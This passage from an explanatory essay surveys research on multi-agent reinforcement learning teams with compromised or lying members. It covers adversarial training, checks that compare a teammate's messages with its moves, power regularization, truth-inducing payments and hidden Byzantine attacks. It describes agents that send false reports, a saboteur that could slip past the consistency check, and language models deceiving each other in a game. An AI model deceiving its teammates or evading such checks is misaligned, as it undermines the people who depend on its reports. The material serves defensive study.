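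A simplified version of their smallest test shows what the belief adds. Two agents play 100 rounds and score 1 in each round in which they choose the same action. They have learned that both should pick "left". Picking left always scores 1 with a loyal partner and 0 with a compromised one, which picks right. Tossing a coin scores ½ on average with either. An agent should therefore pick left as long as it thinks the chance of a compromised partner is below one half. If the partner is compromised, the first mismatch reveals it, and the agent tosses coins from then on, for a total of about 50. An agent that tossed coins from the start would also score about 50 with a compromised partner, but it would score only about 50 with a loyal one, instead of 100.

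Training repeats these steps:

1. In half the episodes everyone is loyal. In the rest, the trainer picks one agent at random to be compromised for the whole episode.
2. The agents act. Loyal ones use their own histories and the output of a belief network, while the adversary knows who is who.
3. The trainer, which also knows the true types, corrects the belief network.
4. It changes the adversary's policy to lower the team's return and the loyal policies to raise it. The adversary gets five or ten times as many updates, so that the team always trains against something close to the worst case.

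The researchers tested this on a matching game like the one above, a task where four agents gather food on a grid, and a StarCraft battle in which four units, one of them compromised, face three enemies. They then froze each team and trained a new adversary from scratch for every position in it, which is a demanding test because the attacker could adapt to the finished defence.

The method scored close to the best possible under attack in all three tasks, and did about as well as a version that was told which agents were compromised. Averaged over several kinds of disturbance, including random teammates and noisy observations, it beat the baselines by 5.8% in the matching game, 5.9% in the food task and 25.5% in StarCraft. When no agent was compromised, it scored about as well as ordinary MAPPO.

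The StarCraft battles also show that a teammate can mislead without a message channel. Against a team trained with fixed probabilities, the adversary moved forward as though to shield two damaged units. They fell back, and the enemy destroyed another weak unit that their retreat had exposed. The trained beliefs prevented this kind of mistake. But each test had at most one compromised agent, and the rules kept it from blocking or shooting its teammates.

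The protection may also be narrower than it first appeared. The 2023 paper reports that the method withstands tampering with an agent's observations, although training never included this. But in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, say that the method remains vulnerable to such tampering. They ran 82,620 experiments of their own, covering robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. Policies that coped well with disturbed actions did not reliably cope with disturbed observations, and policies that coped with small disturbances to every agent could fail under a large disturbance to one.

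They also found that better training settings, with no special defence, improved robustness by 35% on average and ordinary teamwork by 53%. A new defence can therefore look better than it is when tested against a badly tuned baseline. Letting all agents share one network, a common way to speed up training, often made teams less robust.

### Comparing a teammate's words with its moves

When one explorer in Blumenkamp and Prorok's grid task became selfish and sent false coverage maps, retraining the others removed its advantage. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) proposes a defence for the same task that is meant to work without retraining. Each agent estimates what it would do if it had seen what its teammate reports, then compares that with what the teammate does.

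Suppose the selfish agent wants the cells on its right, so it reports that they are already covered and that the cells on its left are free. The check works as follows:

1. The listener feeds the reported observation into its own critic, which rates going left as the best move.
2. It sees the sender go right.
3. It subtracts the value of going right from the value of going left. If the difference is above a threshold, the move doesn't fit the message.
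4. It lowers the probability that it will use this sender's messages. The drop is larger if the sender has been inconsistent often before. A consistent move raises the probability again.

Every agent starts with full trust. The check needs no extra training, but it requires agents to send observations in a form others can evaluate. It also assumes that they all have the same policy (or publish their own), and that a third party can confirm where each agent is.

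In teams of one selfish and three cooperative agents, the check protected coverage about as well as a filter trained to reject unusual messages. The researchers then retrained the cooperative agents alongside the selfish one, which changed the code they used in their messages. The filter stopped working because honest messages now looked unusual, but the check was unaffected. Its main drawback was that agents distrusted honest teammates more often than they trusted the selfish one, and so discarded useful information. An honest team would lose information this way too, though the published results don't include one.

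The selfish agent never trained against the check, so these results don't show whether it could have learned to get around it. To pass, it would have to move as though its false report were true, which means giving up the cells it was lying to get. The check is therefore well suited to a selfish liar. A saboteur whose only goal is to make the team fail can pass without giving up anything, by reporting a false observation and then acting as though it were true.

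### Depending less on each teammate

A team can also limit the damage in advance, without working out who is lying. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define the power of agent j over agent i as

(i's expected return if j acts as usual) − (i's expected return if j takes its most harmful action for one step)

Each agent then maximises its ordinary return minus λ times the power that others hold over it, summed over the episode. In their smallest example, option X pays 3 but a hostile partner can reduce that to 0, while option Y pays 2 whatever the partner does. X is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent prefers Y once λ is above one third. Li and Dennis prove that the agent behaves as though, with probability λ, a teammate would act against it for one step.

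This gives a way to decide how far to rely on a teammate's reports. At the footbridge, robot B earned 9 on average with honest reports from A and 7 without any. If A reversed every report, B would cross only the weak bridges and average −2. If the probability of this is λ, B earns 9 − 11λ on average by listening, so it should ignore A when λ is above 2/11, or about 18%. If A is honest, ignoring it lowers the team's average from 9 to 7.

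Guarding against sabotage reduced the team's output less in Li and Dennis's main experiment, a version of Overcooked with a shared pot in the middle and a private pot further away for each cook. A team makes nine soups if one cook uses the shared pot, but the other cook can then spoil the soup with a wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight.

| Training (λ = 0.25) | Reward | Power over cook 1 | Power over cook 2 |
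|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| With a penalty for power | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

Both cooks were cooperating when the researchers measured these rewards, so the team lost 10% of its reward to a protection it didn't need. The protection reduced the harm that either cook could do in a single step by about 60%.

The researchers also tried a method that needs less computation, which makes the partner act harmfully at random during training with probability λ. It did nearly as well here, but it was unreliable in a version where a wrong ingredient caused an explosion that lost the team 100,000 points. In that version λ was only 0.0001, so the harmful action came up too rarely for the agents to learn from it. The explicit penalty still kept them away from the shared pot, again reducing the reward by about 10%.

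Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024), in *The Power in Communication*, apply the idea to messages. They compare an agent's expected return after the message it received with its return after the most harmful message it could have received, and penalise the difference. In one of their games, a blue agent has to open its door together with a red agent, and a third agent tells blue whether red is on its side. Blue earns 1 if it trusts the message and opens its door at once, but only ½ if it waits until it can see red's door open.

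When the messages were hostile, an ordinary blue agent averaged 0.37, while one trained with the penalty averaged 0.50, the amount it gets by waiting. In an honest team, the same caution should lose about half the reward. The training result that the paper labels "cooperative", 0.46, is consistent with this, but that training gives red a negative reward, as in the competitive game, so the result isn't a clean measurement of the loss.

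In the second game, where three predators looked for a prey on a small grid, the penalty had no visible downside. Ordinary predators always succeeded in the cooperative version but always failed in the competitive version with messages switched on. Predators trained with the penalty always succeeded in both. They could presumably find the prey by searching for themselves, since even ordinary predators found it 84% of the time without messages. Reducing dependence on messages hurts a team much more when agents, like B at the bridge, have no other way to find things out.

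### Making the truth pay

The defences described so far leave the misleading member's goals unchanged. Honesty training, as used with the simulated traders, is meant to change the agent, while payments change what it gains from a false report.

In the flooded village, robot A knew the share x of a truckload that the village needed, and wanted robot B to send b = 0.1 more than that. Ordinary messages could convey only "low" or "high". The robots' operator can get exact reports with a simple charge:

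1. Before the survey, the operator gives A a fixed payment of 0.1.
2. A surveys the village and reports a number r.
3. B sends exactly r.
4. The operator charges A 0.2 × r.

Leaving out the fixed payment, which A gets whatever it says, A's total loss is

(r − x − 0.1)² + 0.2r = (r − x)² + 0.2x + 0.01

The report r now appears only in the first term, so A does best to report x exactly. If the village needs 0.3, reporting the truth costs A 0.07, while reporting 0.2 or 0.4 costs it 0.08. The average need is one half, so the charge and the fixed payment cancel out on average. The arrangement cuts A's average loss from 0.041 to 0.01 and B's from 0.031 to zero. For any other bias b, the right charge is 2b per unit.

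The rule depends on several assumptions, and some of them are fragile:

- **The operator knows the bias.** If the true bias is 0.15, a charge of 0.2 cancels only part of it, and A exaggerates by 0.05. If B starts to correct for this, the two are back in the original game with a bias of 0.05, where A can use at most three messages.
- **The money goes to someone other than B.** If B received the charge, it would gain from higher reports. It could get them by always sending 0.1 less than A reports, because A would then add 0.1 to every figure.
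- **A cares about the payments.** For a trained agent, they have to be part of the reward it learned from. An agent under an attacker's control would pay any price to do damage.

If the operator designed A, the charge is also roundabout. Aiming for b more than the village needs is mathematically the same as getting a bonus of 2b for every unit delivered, so the operator could remove the bonus. Payments make more sense when A belongs to another company and the operator can't change A's reward.

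Reports that B can verify may remove the need for payments. Suppose A can show B its survey or keep it back, but can't forge it. If A stays silent, B does best to send the average need of the villages about which A would stay silent. A wants more supplies, so it gains by showing the survey for the neediest of those villages. B then infers a lower need from silence, so A gains by showing the next survey too, and so on down to the village that needs nothing. This works only if B knows that A has a survey, because otherwise A may be silent because it has nothing to show. The same logic may help explain why language models in Four Bridges deceived less once everyone knew that one of them had the information.

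When checking everything would take too much effort, the operator can check at random. Suppose a lie gains an agent g if it goes unnoticed, and the operator catches it with probability q, cancels the gain and imposes a fine f. The agent then benefits from lying, on average, only if (1 − q)g is more than qf. The selfish explorer gained about 37 points per episode compared with an ordinary team member. If the operator checked one episode in ten, the fine would have to be at least about 330 points to remove that advantage. A fine that large would also severely penalize honest agents when there is a false alarm.

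### Members that adapt or wait

A compromised member can do harm before the team is deployed. In *Model and Method*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) interfered with agents' choices of action during training, with changes small enough to look like ordinary random exploration. The attacks damaged the team's performance considerably, even though the learning algorithm had access to the results and could adapt to them. Retraining a team is therefore a safe remedy only if the attacker can't interfere with the retraining.

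A member that does nothing wrong for a long time is even harder to defend against. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team that learns while some members may secretly replace their planned actions. The team observes its own plan, the reward and the next state, but not what the compromised members did. The goal is to find a plan that guarantees a good return even if those members choose the most harmful actions.

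Their impossibility proof needs only two possible worlds. In a simple case of this kind, the team chooses between plans 1 and 2 in each episode. One plan is safe and gives a reward of 1 whatever the compromised member does. The other gives 1 if the member behaves and 0 if it doesn't. Plan 1 is safe in the first world, and plan 2 is safe in the second. As long as the member behaves, every episode gives a reward of 1 in both worlds, so the team can't learn which plan is safe. Over K such episodes, any method of choosing must pick the vulnerable plan at least K/2 times on average in one of the two worlds, even if the team knows which member is compromised.

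Sun and Wang show that the total shortfall in guaranteed return is the sum of two parts: the gap between the best guaranteed return and what the team earned, and how much more damage the compromised members could have done. Their algorithm keeps the first part growing no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes, K, so its average per episode shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can control the second part from this feedback alone. If the attackers always do their worst, the second part is zero and the team learns to protect itself without identifying them. The algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest for now because one of its steps has no known efficient method.

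A good record is therefore weak evidence that a team is safe, just as it is weak evidence that a member is honest. The liar who waited for a tied vote had the best record of the five. Designers can look for vulnerable plans by training an adversary against the finished team in a simulator, as Li, Guo and colleagues did, but a weak adversary may miss flaws that a stronger one would exploit.
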